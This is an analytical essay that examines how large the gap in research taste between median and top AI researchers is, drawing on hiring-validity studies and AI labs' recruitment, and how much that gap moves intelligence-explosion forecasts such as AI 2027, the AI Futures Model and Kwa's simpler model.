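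A company that overrates the gap pays too much for the best researchers and spends too little on chips and ordinary researchers. Its staff probably share its beliefs, so they exaggerate the gap in surveys too. Suppose a company of the best researchers would be 3 times as fast as a company of median ones, but everyone in the industry believes it would be 6 times as fast. Top salaries and survey answers would then both be too high. If everyone believed the figure was 2, both would be too low.

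If a company misjudges who its best researchers are, the gap between them and the rest still exists but is harder to see. Suppose a tenth of its researchers are three times as productive as the rest, but it gives its highest salaries to a random tenth. On average, the highest-paid group would be no more productive than everyone else. An economist who compared pay with results would find no quality gap, and the company might conclude that talent doesn't matter much.

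### How well do employers predict performance?

Psychologists usually judge a hiring method by the correlation between candidates' scores and their job performance, where 0 means the method is useless and 1 means it is perfect. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) concluded that these correlations are considerably lower than researchers had thought. The table compares the standard estimates from 1998 with the revised figures from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

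| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions for everyone) | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the candidate's work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The estimates fell mainly because of a change to a statistical correction. When employers hire people with high scores, scores vary less among employees than among applicants, which weakens the correlation. Earlier researchers adjusted the correlation in every study upwards to compensate. But about 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job, and their employers had mostly chosen them in other ways. Their scores varied almost as much as applicants' scores, so the adjustment was far too large.

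Results also vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, Sackett and colleagues give an 80% range of 0.18 to 0.66. Combining six methods gives about 0.61. A later analysis, *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025), covered more than 30,000 people. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), it found that interviews explain only 9% of the variance in performance, a correlation of 0.3.

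Kulikowski disputes the revision in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, objecting that Sackett and colleagues often didn't correct for the narrower range of scores and didn't account for job complexity. The second point could matter for research, which is among the most complex jobs. *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) still defends the tests. But even on the old figures, no single method in the table does better than 0.54.

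It's hard to say how much of this applies to elite AI research. Frontier companies choose from a narrow pool, which makes prediction harder. If the finalists' scores vary only half as much as all applicants' scores, a correlation of 0.4 drops to about 0.21. Most of the studies also used ratings of overall job performance, which may not separate a good researcher from one who could invent something as important as the transformer. On the other hand, employers can learn far more from a well-known researcher's papers, code and former colleagues than from an interview.

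In a more direct test of how well people judge AI research, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*) showed 25 language-processing researchers pairs of ideas from their own fields and asked which had worked better. Five people judged each pair, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. The best person on each topic was right 60% of the time, but Wen and colleagues identified those people by their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs each, the top scorer would get about 69% right on average, so the 60% is no evidence that anyone was good at this.

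The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, and there were only 45 pairs, so the result doesn't show that researchers can't judge their own projects. It does suggest that a company shouldn't hire people because their ideas sound good. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), experienced researchers carried out ideas written by people and by AI, spending roughly 100 hours on each. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) reports that experts had earlier rated the AI's ideas as more novel, but that this advantage disappeared once researchers had tried them.

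### A star who looks 3.6 times as good

Suppose a company's assessments have a correlation of 0.4 with true quality. Candidates who look 3 standard deviations above the mean are, on average, only 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 standard deviations above it. The rest of their apparent advantage is luck or error, an effect called regression to the mean.

In the AI Futures Model, each standard deviation multiplies research taste by about 1.5. The candidate therefore looks about 3.6 times as good as the median researcher, but is typically about 1.7 times as good. Roughly one in forty such candidates is at least as good as they look, and one in ten is worse than the median researcher.

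The next table repeats the calculation for other correlations. The last column uses a much wider spread, in which the best researcher in a thousand is 26 times as good as the median.

| Assessment | Correlation | True quality if the candidate looks 3.6x | True quality if the candidate looks 24x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 1.3x | 1.8x |
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 1.7x | 3.8x |
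| Six methods combined | 0.61 | 2.2x | 6.9x |
| Perfect | 1.00 | 3.6x | 24x |

A company only makes a mistake here if it takes its assessments at face value. One that allows for errors in them would pay for a 1.7x researcher and, on average, get one. But its salaries would then understate the gap between the median researcher and the true best, because it can't tell who they are. Poor information can therefore make salaries overstate or understate that gap, depending on whether companies allow for it.

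### The winner's curse

Bidding wars can push pay too high even if companies' estimates are right on average. Suppose a researcher would be worth $20 million a year to any of five companies, and their estimates average that figure, with a standard deviation of $5 million. The highest estimate will be about $25.8 million on average. If every company bids up to its estimate, the price will settle near the second highest, at about $22.5 million. If the standard deviation were $20 million, the price would be about $30 million. Economists call this the winner's curse, since the winner is usually the company that overestimated the most. A careful company can avoid it by bidding less than its estimate.

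The current employer makes this worse for outside bidders, because it has seen the person's work. If it could match an offer and chooses not to, the winner should worry a little. (People also change jobs for reasons that money can't fix, so this is only a weak warning.)

News stories mostly report offers that won a researcher or were meant to. Estimates of star pay based on these stories, such as Epoch AI's, therefore tend to draw on researchers whom somebody overrated.

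### What did Meta get for its money?

Meta's 2025 recruitment drive is probably the best-known case. The reported offers, including one above $200 million, show roughly how much Meta was willing to pay, but not what most of its recruits received.

Some of them have left. According to Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, Tulloch, who became known as one of the best-paid employees in the technology industry, was leaving in September 2026. He had delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models and assistant, and his reasons for leaving are unclear. Alexandr Wang, whom Zuckerberg put in charge of the new effort, was still leading Meta Superintelligence Labs in November.

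Meta was also still hiring prominent researchers. Luke Metz joined from OpenAI in August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). By then Meta had seen a year of work from its first recruits, and it would presumably have become less keen on hiring people like them if it thought they had been a waste of money. But we don't know what it paid Metz, and companies can be slow to admit an expensive mistake.

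Meta's models have become competitive, at least in some areas. Meta presented the lab's first model in *Introducing Muse Spark* in April 2026. In October, *Muse Wonder* (2026) claimed state-of-the-art performance on personal and professional tasks for agents, though this is Meta's description of its own product.

Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember, Meta's small model from November, scored 36 on the Artificial Analysis Index, a combined benchmark score. Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5 also scored 36, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. On FrontierCode, a test of real engineering tasks, Haiku scored 34.9% and Ember 27.2%. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) puts Ember's cost at about a third of Haiku's for the same index score, though this depends on Meta's cost estimates.

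Muse Spark 1.3 did badly in a test closer to AI research. Kanke gave six models recent papers and asked them to propose five experiments for each. When Muse Spark 1.3 worked alone, AI judges considered an average of 0.14 of its five proposals sound, valuable and new, compared with 3 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. But Kanke counts Muse Spark 1.3 as one of the two smaller models in the test, and two of the AI judges were also among the models tested. The result is therefore weak evidence about Meta's models, and weaker still about its researchers.

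We can't tell from this whether Meta judged its recruits correctly, because we can't see what it would have built without them. It also had its existing staff, its data and a huge number of chips, and the recruits may have brought useful secrets from their old companies. Competitors were improving too, so Meta's researchers could have been excellent even if Meta never took the lead. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

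The effect of the recruits might also be too small to see. Suppose a company replaces 50 of its 1,000 median researchers with people who look 3.6 times as good, and that researchers' contributions add up. Total output rises by 13% if the recruits really are that good, and by 3.5% if they are only 1.7 times as good. With computing power growing several-fold a year, nobody could tell from benchmark scores which had happened.

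### Strong results from cheaper teams

Some of the most important results in AI came from people who weren't paid star salaries. Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network. Google then bought the start-up that came out of Hinton's laboratory and hired all three. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and money is all you need* describes this as the start of a wider shift of AI research from universities to large companies. The students presumably weren't much better researchers when Google hired them than when they built AlexNet.

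A more recent example is DeepSeek, which had a much smaller staff than OpenAI when it released R1 in January 2025. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding benchmarks. Other Chinese companies also compete with few resources. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. These companies may rely on talent, but also on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Matching an existing model is also easier than being first.

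These cases show that poorly paid researchers can do excellent work, but they don't show which error companies make. The gap may be small, so that ordinary researchers can do what stars do, or it may be large, and the people on these teams were stars whom richer employers had overlooked. AlexNet fits the second explanation better, given what Hinton and his students went on to do. We also remember these few small teams because they succeeded, out of thousands that didn't.

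### The case for trusting the companies

Companies know much more about their own staff than they can learn from an interview. If performance on one project has a correlation of 0.4 with a researcher's quality, average performance over ten independent projects has a correlation of about 0.81. Someone who still looks 3.6 times as good as the median after ten projects is typically 2.8 times as good. The field is small, so companies can also ask people who have worked with a candidate elsewhere. OpenAI already knew Metz's work when it rehired him earlier in 2026, after he had spent time at the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

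However, real projects aren't independent, since researchers who succeed early get more chips for later projects. Results may also depend heavily on the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI models' compute efficiency relative to experts often differed by orders of magnitude between tasks. If people are anywhere near as uneven, a few successes on similar problems are weak evidence of how well someone would do on a different one.

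Colleagues' opinions are also noisy. Sackett and colleagues use a reliability of 0.60 for measures of job performance, and cite 0.46 for managers. Reliability here is roughly the correlation between two people's ratings of the same employees. If raters' errors are independent, a single rating would correlate at about 0.77 with true performance, or 0.68 for managers.

Companies lose money when they misjudge researchers, but the losses may be too small for them to learn much from. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and $30 million for a disappointing researcher is less than 0.1% of that. A company that wastes the money may never notice, because it can't see how the same project would have gone with somebody else in charge.

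AI companies can rank their researchers more easily than they can measure the gap between the best and the rest. A company can learn who its best researchers are by watching them work next to their colleagues. To learn how much better they are, it would have to give them and their colleagues comparable projects and equal resources, and companies have little reason to let a median researcher run an important project just to find out. So companies probably know roughly who their best current researchers are, are less sure about outsiders, and have little more than impressions of the size of the gap.

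### How far does the error reach?

Pay and employee surveys can't independently confirm the size of the gap, because both reflect the same people's judgments. Researchers help decide whom to hire and promote, and survey respondents know which colleagues their company treats as stars. Averaging two estimates reduces the typical error by 29% if their errors are independent, but by only 5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

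Other parts of the intelligence explosion argument don't depend on anyone's opinion of researchers. The estimates of r from image recognition use measured efficiency and the number of researchers. But forecasters rely on opinions when they estimate how much better AI systems will become at research. Davidson's more pessimistic estimate, which put r below 1, relied on a survey comparing top researchers with median ones. If the respondents overrated the gap, even that estimate was too optimistic.

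A company can judge AI researchers much more accurately than human ones, because it can give the same system the same problem many times. Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.5 six times on each of seven tasks, at an average cost of $282 per attempt. All 42 attempts cost about $12,000, less than two human attempts. A company that badly misjudges its human researchers could still find out which of its AI systems does the best research, at least on problems with a clear score.

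AI systems can also learn taste from results, which doesn't require a company to judge whose taste is worth copying. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 past comparisons between ideas. Its accuracy on new pairs rose from about 52% to 77%. It was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs that the experts judged, and its accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%. These scores are modest, and the task is narrow.

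Some research gives less clear feedback. The results of choosing a research direction may take a year or more to appear, and companies can't repeat the choice hundreds of times. For decisions like these, a company might instead train its AI systems on the judgements of its most respected researchers. If the correlation between its ratings of researchers and their actual quality were 0.4, it would mostly be copying people who are 1.7 times as good as the median, while believing that they are 3.6 times as good.

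## How far do takeoff forecasts move when the gap is changed?

Takeoff forecasts estimate how quickly AI could go from automating part of AI research to being far better than people at all of it. Two forecasts from the AI Futures Project use the median-to-top gap as an input. In the April 2025 forecast that accompanied the AI 2027 scenario, narrowing the gap from 6.25 to 2 lowers the speed-up that a superhuman AI researcher provides from 26 times to 15 times. In the forecast that replaced it in December 2025, the gap also affects whether progress keeps accelerating, and widening it from 3.7 to a little over 5 is enough to change that outcome in the central case.

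### Seven times three times two and a half

In the AI 2027 forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superhuman AI researcher as a system that matches a company's best human researcher, works 30 times as fast, and runs in 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers. They estimate its progress multiplier by starting with the company's human staff and adding one advantage at a time.

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate the effect of speed. If everyone works 30 times as fast on the same chips, each person has a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in computing power would slow them to 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because frontier research needs more chips, and extrapolate to about 22% for a thirtyfold cut. The multiplier so far is 30 × 0.22,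 or about 7.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that having 30 times as many researchers makes progress another 3 times as fast, since the extra copies can check experiments for bugs and stop unpromising ones early. Raising every researcher to the level of the best multiplies the speed by a further 2.5, the square root of the surveyed gap of 6.25, which brings the total speedup to 52.5. But AI researchers that are near-copies of each other would share blind spots, and they make what they call a wild guess that this roughly halves the total, to 26.

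Kokotajlo and Lifland also tried a shortcut. They started from the fivefold speed-up that Forethought's interviewees expected from fast copies of every colleague, doubled it because only about half of current progress comes from software, and multiplied by 2.5 for quality, which gave 24. They were surprised that the two methods gave such similar results, and settled on 25. However, both methods use the same 2.5, so the similarity is not evidence about the gap. Another method, which multiplied many separate speed-ups, gave 417, which they rejected as too high.

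### Changing only the gap

Without the factor for quality, the multiplier falls from 26 to 10.4. For any other gap, it is 10.4 times the square root of the gap. If all researchers were equally good, a superhuman AI researcher would still make progress about 10 times as fast. If the best were a hundred times as good as the median, the figure would be 104. That is only 4 times the original 26, although the gap is 16 times as wide as the surveyed one.

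The next milestone, which Kokotajlo and Lifland call a superintelligent AI researcher, is much more sensitive to the gap. They place it twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median, on a logarithmic scale. They assume that only research taste makes much difference by then, so they multiply by the surveyed taste gap of 3.25 twice. The result is 10.6, which they round to 10, raising the multiplier from 25 to 250. With a taste gap of 1.5, the same step would raise the multiplier by a factor of only 2.25.

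To turn multipliers into dates, they guess how long each step would take human researchers working without AI. It would take 4 years to get from a superhuman coder, which matches the best human at coding but not necessarily at taste, to a superhuman AI researcher, and 19 more to reach the superintelligent one. The multiplier rises at a steady percentage rate as the work gets done. If it rises from A to B, then H years of human work take:

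(H ÷ A) × (1 − A/B) ÷ ln(B/A) years

For H = 19, A = 25 and B = 250, the formula gives 0.3 years, which is the published median.

The next table reworks Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast and does not show their own results. It changes only the gap, so the superhuman coder's multiplier stays at 5. The taste gap of 3.25 comes from a survey, and the others are illustrative. Taste accounts for roughly the same share of the overall gap in each row.

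| Overall gap | Taste gap | Multiplier, superhuman AI researcher | Multiplier, superintelligent AI researcher | Time from coder to superhuman researcher | Time from superhuman to superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10x | 10x | 7 months | none |
| 2 | 1.5 | 15x | 33x | 6 months | 11 months |
| 6.25 | 3.25 | 26x | 275x | 5 months | 3 months |
| 100 | 20 | 104x | about 42,000x | 3 months | 11 days |

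The wait for a superhuman AI researcher hardly depends on the gap, because most of that wait passes while the multiplier is still close to 5. The gap matters far more afterwards. With a gap of 2, the next step takes 11 months instead of 3. Three professional forecasters made their own estimates for this step, with a median of a year, so narrowing the gap to 2 changes the forecast about as much as using their median would.

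The bottom row is hard to believe. In it, AI research goes 42,000 times as fast as human research at a milestone where Kokotajlo and Lifland expect 250 times. A hundredfold gap doesn't fit their other assumptions, so anyone who believes the gap is that large would have to rethink those assumptions too.

The published forecast gives an 80% interval of 0.04 to 56 years for the same step. Even this interval leaves out uncertainty about the gap, because Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't have time to model uncertainty in the multipliers. Some of the other inputs are just as uncertain. If they had used the poll's 60% instead of lowering it to 40%, the factor for speed would have been about 14 rather than 7. Doubling the multiplier by changing the gap would have required raising the gap from 6.25 to 25.

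### A finish line that moves

The table understates how much a narrow gap matters, because the forecast defines a superintelligent AI researcher in terms of the gap. Such a system needs 10.6 times the best human's taste if the taste gap is 3.25, but only 2.25 times if the gap is 1.5. If all researchers were equally good, a superhuman AI researcher would be superintelligent by definition, which is why the wait in the top row is zero.

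We can instead keep the endpoint at 10.6 times the best human's taste. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that reaching the level of a median researcher takes 10 years of human research, and going from median to best takes another 5. If crossing the gap takes those 5 years however wide it is, taste improves more slowly when the gap is narrow. Reaching the endpoint then takes 3.7 years with an overall gap of 2, 3 months with a gap of 6.25, and about a week with a gap of 100.

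But a narrower gap might take less work to cross. If each doubling of taste takes the same growth in cumulative research, whatever the gap, the three times become about 4.5 months, 3 months and 6 or 7 weeks. So most of the difference between 3.7 years and a week comes from the assumption that every gap takes 5 years to cross. Kokotajlo and Lifland only needed a figure for one gap, so they had no reason to examine that assumption.

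The same assumption determines their estimate of r, which they measure in doublings of research speed rather than software efficiency. They assume that crossing the gap takes 5 years, which raises cumulative research from 10 years to 15, or about 0.6 of a doubling. They take the gain in research speed to be about fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, so r is about 4. If the gain were only twofold, r would be 1.7, and at 1.5-fold it would be exactly 1. In another case they consider, the crossing takes 10 years, and r is 2.3 for a fivefold gain and 1 for a twofold gain. With a narrow enough gap, progress would therefore not accelerate on its own, unless the gap also took less time to cross.

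Changing the gap in 2025 probably wouldn't have changed the dates in the AI 2027 story. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the takeoff forecast mainly set out the team's reasoning. It influenced the spacing of the milestones, but making the fictional takeoff twice as fast or slow would have required a lot of rewriting.

### Taste against difficulty

The newer forecast, the AI Futures Model, tracks research taste explicitly. Thomas Kwa of METR summarised its equations in the discussion of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The part that matters most here is:

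research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ S^β

S is software efficiency, and β measures how quickly further progress gets harder. Experiment throughput depends on coding labour and experiment compute, which are slight complements, so extra coding runs into a shortage of chips. Even unlimited coding labour would speed up research by only a finite amount, for which the forecasters' 90% interval is 2 to 201 times. Taste has no such limit in these equations. Doubling it always doubles research effort, however scarce the chips are. (The full model does cap taste, but far above the human range.)

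Each doubling of effective compute brings m doublings of an AI system's taste. If the company has a fixed number of chips and coding no longer helps, progress speeds up by itself only when m is greater than β. The forecasters call this acceleration a taste-only singularity.

Their published calculation implies that β is about 0.315 and m about 0.248 in the median case. Each doubling of software efficiency then improves the AI's taste by 19%, but research effort has to rise by 24% to keep software growing at the same rate. Because taste improves by less than the required rise in effort, each doubling of research speed takes 2^(β/m − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before. The ratio m/β, which is 0.79 here, plays the same role as r when taste is the only thing that improves.

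The human gap enters through m. At the 99.9th percentile of the model's lognormal distribution, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a researcher has 3.7 times the median taste. If we call this ratio G, each standard deviation multiplies taste by G^(1/3.1). An AI system that gains k standard deviations with each doubling of effective compute therefore has:

m = k × log₂(G) ÷ 3.1

So m is proportional to the logarithm of the gap if k stays fixed. Changing the gap from 3.7 to 2 lowers m by 47%, and changing it to 10 raises m by 76%. The next table shows the median case recalculated this way.

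| Gap at the 99.9th percentile | Taste gained per doubling of effective compute | Length of each doubling of research speed, relative to the last | Rough chance of a taste-only singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.6x | 15% |
| 3.7 (published) | 19% | 1.2x | 38% |
| 5.3 | 24% | 1.0x | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 0.82x | 65% |
| 100 | 83% | 0.64x | nearly 90% |

Lifland's settings give a 38% chance of a taste-only singularity. The other chances are much rougher estimates because they assume that m/β is lognormally distributed across the simulations, which fits the published results only loosely. By these estimates, a taste-only singularity could be anywhere from fairly unlikely to more likely than not, depending on how wide the gap is.

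The tipping point, 5.3, is well within the range of plausible gaps. Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey put the taste gap at 3.25, but eight people's guesses can't rule out a gap of 6. The chance of a taste-only singularity rises gradually as the gap widens, so someone who changes their estimate from 5 to 6 should become only slightly more confident that one will happen, even though the median case switches from slowing down to speeding up.

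### Why did the newer forecast become slower?

With the AI 2027 forecast's median settings, each doubling of research speed takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Only 17% of the AI Futures Model's simulations accelerate at least that quickly. For its median case to match that acceleration with only the gap changed, the gap would have to be about 30.

The forecasters revised one of the forecast's most important results a great deal while barely changing the gap in taste. They attribute most of the revision to k, the speed at which AI systems move through the human range. They became more cautious even though the newer forecast uses a fairly optimistic assumption about how slowly ideas get harder to find.

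Kwa also puts this speed first when summarizing the model's sensitivity analysis. It has a very large effect on the time between an automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and superintelligence. The gap is on a longer list of inputs that could stretch this period beyond six and a half years, which also includes the growth rate of software in 2024, the effect of having a tenth as much experiment compute, and the automated coder's initial level of taste.

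The formula for m helps explain why the gap isn't the most influential parameter. Doubling k doubles m, but doubling m by changing the gap requires squaring the gap, from 3.7 to about 13.7. A large error in the gap can therefore distort a forecast less than a moderate error in k.

### Are AI gains measured in human units?

All of this depends on measuring AI progress in standard deviations of human ability. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) uses historical data on how fast AI systems moved through the human range on various metrics to estimate how quickly taste improves. It then combines this estimate with the gap between top and median researchers, so the gap affects the result.

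The published figures imply that a system gains about 1.35 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives a separate guess of about 1.2, with huge error bars. It assumes that the same increase also brings 3 times as many copies and slightly higher speed. Using 1.2 would lower m to 0.22. The two figures are close, given how uncertain both are, but Redwood Research's standard deviations are for a whole profession rather than the staff of one company.

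Historical data from other skills may also be a poor guide to taste. AI systems might cross the human range quickly in subjects with clear answers and slowly where feedback takes months. The later stages of the model also depend on taste continuing to grow exponentially with each standard deviation above the human range, and Kwa questions whether it does.

If researchers measured the taste of successive AI systems directly, they could estimate m without knowing the human gap. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark allows a crude attempt. In their tests, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute about eight times as efficiently as GPT-5.2. At m = 0.248, an eightfold improvement in taste would take about 12 doublings of effective compute, or an increase of more than 4,000-fold. The two models came out less than a year apart, and even the higher estimates of software progress, combined with the growth in chips,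 imply a far smaller increase over that time.

Taken at face value, this means that taste is improving several times as fast as in the AI Futures Model, and fast enough for a taste-only singularity, but that conclusion is probably too strong because the two models come from different companies, the estimates have wide intervals, and the tasks are short and have clear scores. The newer model's developer may also have trained it on similar tasks. A few more measurements of this kind would probably improve the forecast more than another survey about the best human researchers.

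Because the forecast measures taste in standard deviations, changing the gap also changes how good a system must be to count as superintelligent, as in the older forecast. The AI Futures Project defines a superintelligent AI researcher as one that is twice as many standard deviations above the best human as the best human is above the median. At the published rate of improvement, getting there from the level of the best human takes about 15 doublings of effective compute whether the gap is 2 or 100. The gap determines how much faster research goes along the way and how much taste the system ends up with, which is about 14 times the best human's for a gap of 3.7 and 4 times for a gap of 2.

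### Taste doesn't have to do it alone

A software intelligence explosion does not require a taste-only singularity. *On the Possibility of a Tastularity* argues that better taste adds to gains in speed, in the number of AI copies and in how well they work together. Progress could therefore speed up by itself even if none of these improvements would be enough alone.

In the median case, taste improves by 19% with each doubling of software efficiency, but progress needs a 24% gain. Other gains can make up the difference by raising experiment throughput by only about 5% per doubling. With a gap of 2, they would have to raise it by about 14%. Davidson and Houlden's 23% gain from doubling the number of copies would be enough in both cases. But this comparison mixes assumptions from two differently calibrated models, and in the AI Futures Model, extra coding labour helps less and less as chips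 become the bottleneck.

The AI Futures Model also includes the chips that companies keep buying during a takeoff. Many of its simulations without a taste-only singularity still reach superintelligence quickly. In the median simulation, getting from an automated coder to superintelligence takes 5 years. The model gives a 43% chance that this period lasts less than 3 years. Lifland's own estimate is 60%, partly because his model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

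### Is a company's taste the average of its researchers'?

In the model, AI systems replace the researchers they surpass, and the company's taste is the average across everyone. Kwa criticises the averaging because the best researchers can set the direction for everyone else. He thinks the top 0.3% of staff probably add more than 0.3% × 3.7 to the company's taste.

Under the model's assumptions, the average researcher has 1.09 times the median researcher's taste. If an AI system replaced everyone with worse taste than its own, a system with median taste would raise the company's average taste by only 12%, and one at the 90th percentile would raise it by 61%. A system that matched the best researchers would raise the average to 3.4 times its original level. But if the best researchers already chose every important experiment, matching their taste would add almost nothing.

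The AI 2027 forecast falls between these extremes because it assumes that today's staff already capture half of the gap. The table compares how much taste improves when everyone reaches the level of the best researchers.

| Gap | Company's taste is the average | Staff already capture half of the gap | The best already choose every experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0x | 1.4x | 1x |
| 3.7 | 3.4x | 1.9x | 1x |
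| 10 | 7.6x | 3.2x | 1x |

How a company uses its best people can therefore matter as much as how good they are. A company with a gap of 10 that already captures half of it gains less than a company with a gap of 3.7 where everyone's taste counts equally.

The forecasters replied that they had meant to try an alternative to averaging but ran out of time. A more realistic version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and AI system controls, which they think would be complicated. Their model also leaves out the possibility that humans and AI systems with different kinds of taste could help each other.

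Kwa's criticism affects the size of the initial jump and how early AI systems begin to contribute, but not the condition for a taste-only singularity, which is that m is greater than β. After AI takes over the research, all the copies have the same taste, so it no longer matters how the model averages across researchers.

### A model with no taste term

Kwa also built a simpler model in February 2026. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't treat taste separately from other research skills. Its main equation is:

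growth rate of software efficiency = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ ÷ S^β

L is human labour, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Human researchers concentrate on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as much labour if AI can do half of the tasks, and 100 times as much if AI can do 99%. But the exponent α is small, typically about 0.2, so 100 times the labour makes software progress only about 2.5 times as fast.

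The model's median date for 99% automation is in 2032. In most simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. The model doesn't include the gap between the best researchers and the rest, so these results can't be recalculated for a different gap. They are most sensitive to β and to how much more capable AI has to become to automate the remaining tasks. Labour's importance relative to computing power has surprisingly little effect, since both grow quickly.

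This supports the view that AI progress could speed up enormously without any superstar researchers, human or artificial. But it doesn't show that a software intelligence explosion is possible without them, because Kwa assumes that computing power grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and keeps growing after that. He also built the model to predict when AI will automate research, not what happens next. He says takeoff could be faster than the model implies if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient.

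Researcher quality could still affect f. If 5% of research tasks need better taste than AI systems have, f can't rise above 95%, and automation can multiply human labour by at most 20. At α = 0.2, software progress would then be 1.8 times as fast instead of 2.5. The loss is fairly small only because the model gives labour so little weight and leaves out any effect of better taste on how productive experiments are.

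Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1, and the AI Futures Model's median is near the bottom of it. The two models measure research effort slightly differently, so the comparison is loose. If β were 0.65, in the middle of Kwa's range, a taste-only singularity would require a gap of about 30 rather than 5.3, and at β = 1 it would require a gap of almost 200.

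## Does a wide gap bring an intelligence explosion nearer or delay it?

A wide gap between median and top researchers makes an AI system that matches the best more valuable, but such a system may also take longer to build. Until it exists, a few excellent people, who can't be copied, still have to choose the most important experiments. Whether a wide gap brings an intelligence explosion nearer depends mainly on how AI systems progress through the range of human ability. It does if they cross the gap in about the same time however wide it is, but it delays the explosion if their research taste doubles at a steady rate, because a wider gap then takes longer to cross.

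If a company's best researcher already chooses every experiment, an AI system with the median researcher's taste makes no difference. Research speeds up only once AI has better taste than that researcher. The table starts from an AI system with median taste and leaves out any feedback from faster research.

| Gap | Years to match the best human, if taste doubles every year | Years to be ten times as good as the best, if taste doubles every year | Years to match the best human, if every gap takes three years | Years to be ten times as good as the best, if every gap takes three years |
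|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4.3 | 3 | 13 |
| 8 | 3 | 6.3 | 3 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 10 | 3 | 4.5 |

If AI's taste doubles every year, widening the gap from a factor of 2 to a factor of 100 means that AI needs more than five extra years to become ten times as good as the best human. If AI instead crosses the gap in three years whatever its size, the same widening gets AI to that level more than eight years sooner, because its taste then multiplies by 4.6 each year rather than 1.26.

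### How long is the road from typical to top?

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that people working without AI, on a fixed stock of chips, would need 5 years to get from an AI system that matches a company's median researcher to one that matches its best. Their 80% interval is 1 to 25 years.

They build this estimate around the superhuman coder, which they expect to have the taste of a researcher at the 25th percentile. They think AI would match the median researcher overall up to three human-only years before that, since superb coding makes up for somewhat poor taste. For the rest of the road, they consider what the coder might still lack:

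- Nothing much, because it already is a top researcher or very nearly one (15% likely, no extra time).
- Practice that new training environments could provide without much more computing power (25%, about 2 years).
- Practice that needs much more computing power, such as running big research projects (30%, about 5 years).
- Something that requires a scientific advance, such as learning from less data or without clear right answers (30%, about 5 years).

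None of this reasoning uses the size of the gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland ask which skills would be missing, and the answer could be the same whether the best researchers are twice or a hundred times as good as the median.

AI would also shorten the wait by helping with the research. If the progress multiplier rises steadily from 5 to 25, as in the AI Futures Project's forecast, research that would take humans alone 5 years takes about six months, and the interval becomes five weeks to two and a half years. If the multiplier starts at 2, the same research takes about 11 months. The AI Futures Project has since become less optimistic about how much AI speeds up research before full automation, which is largely why its newer model puts the full automation of coding three to five years later.

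In a Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimates how long AI would take to go from matching an AI company's median employee to matching its best few researchers. He imagines a field of 2 million people, in which the company's median employee is about 1.5 standard deviations above the field's median and its best few researchers are about 4.5 above. He guesses that AI gains about 1.2 standard deviations with each tenfold increase in effective compute, so gaining 3 standard deviations would take roughly a 300-fold increase. At his estimate of recent growth in effective compute, 15-fold a year, that would take about two years without any acceleration.

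Greenblatt's two years include growth in chips. If about half of recent progress came from software, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, the same progress would take about four years with software alone, which is closer to their five years.

Greenblatt's evidence is thin, though, and none of it comes from tests of taste. GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview, o1 and o3, each improved on its predecessor by about one standard deviation in competitive programming and mathematics.

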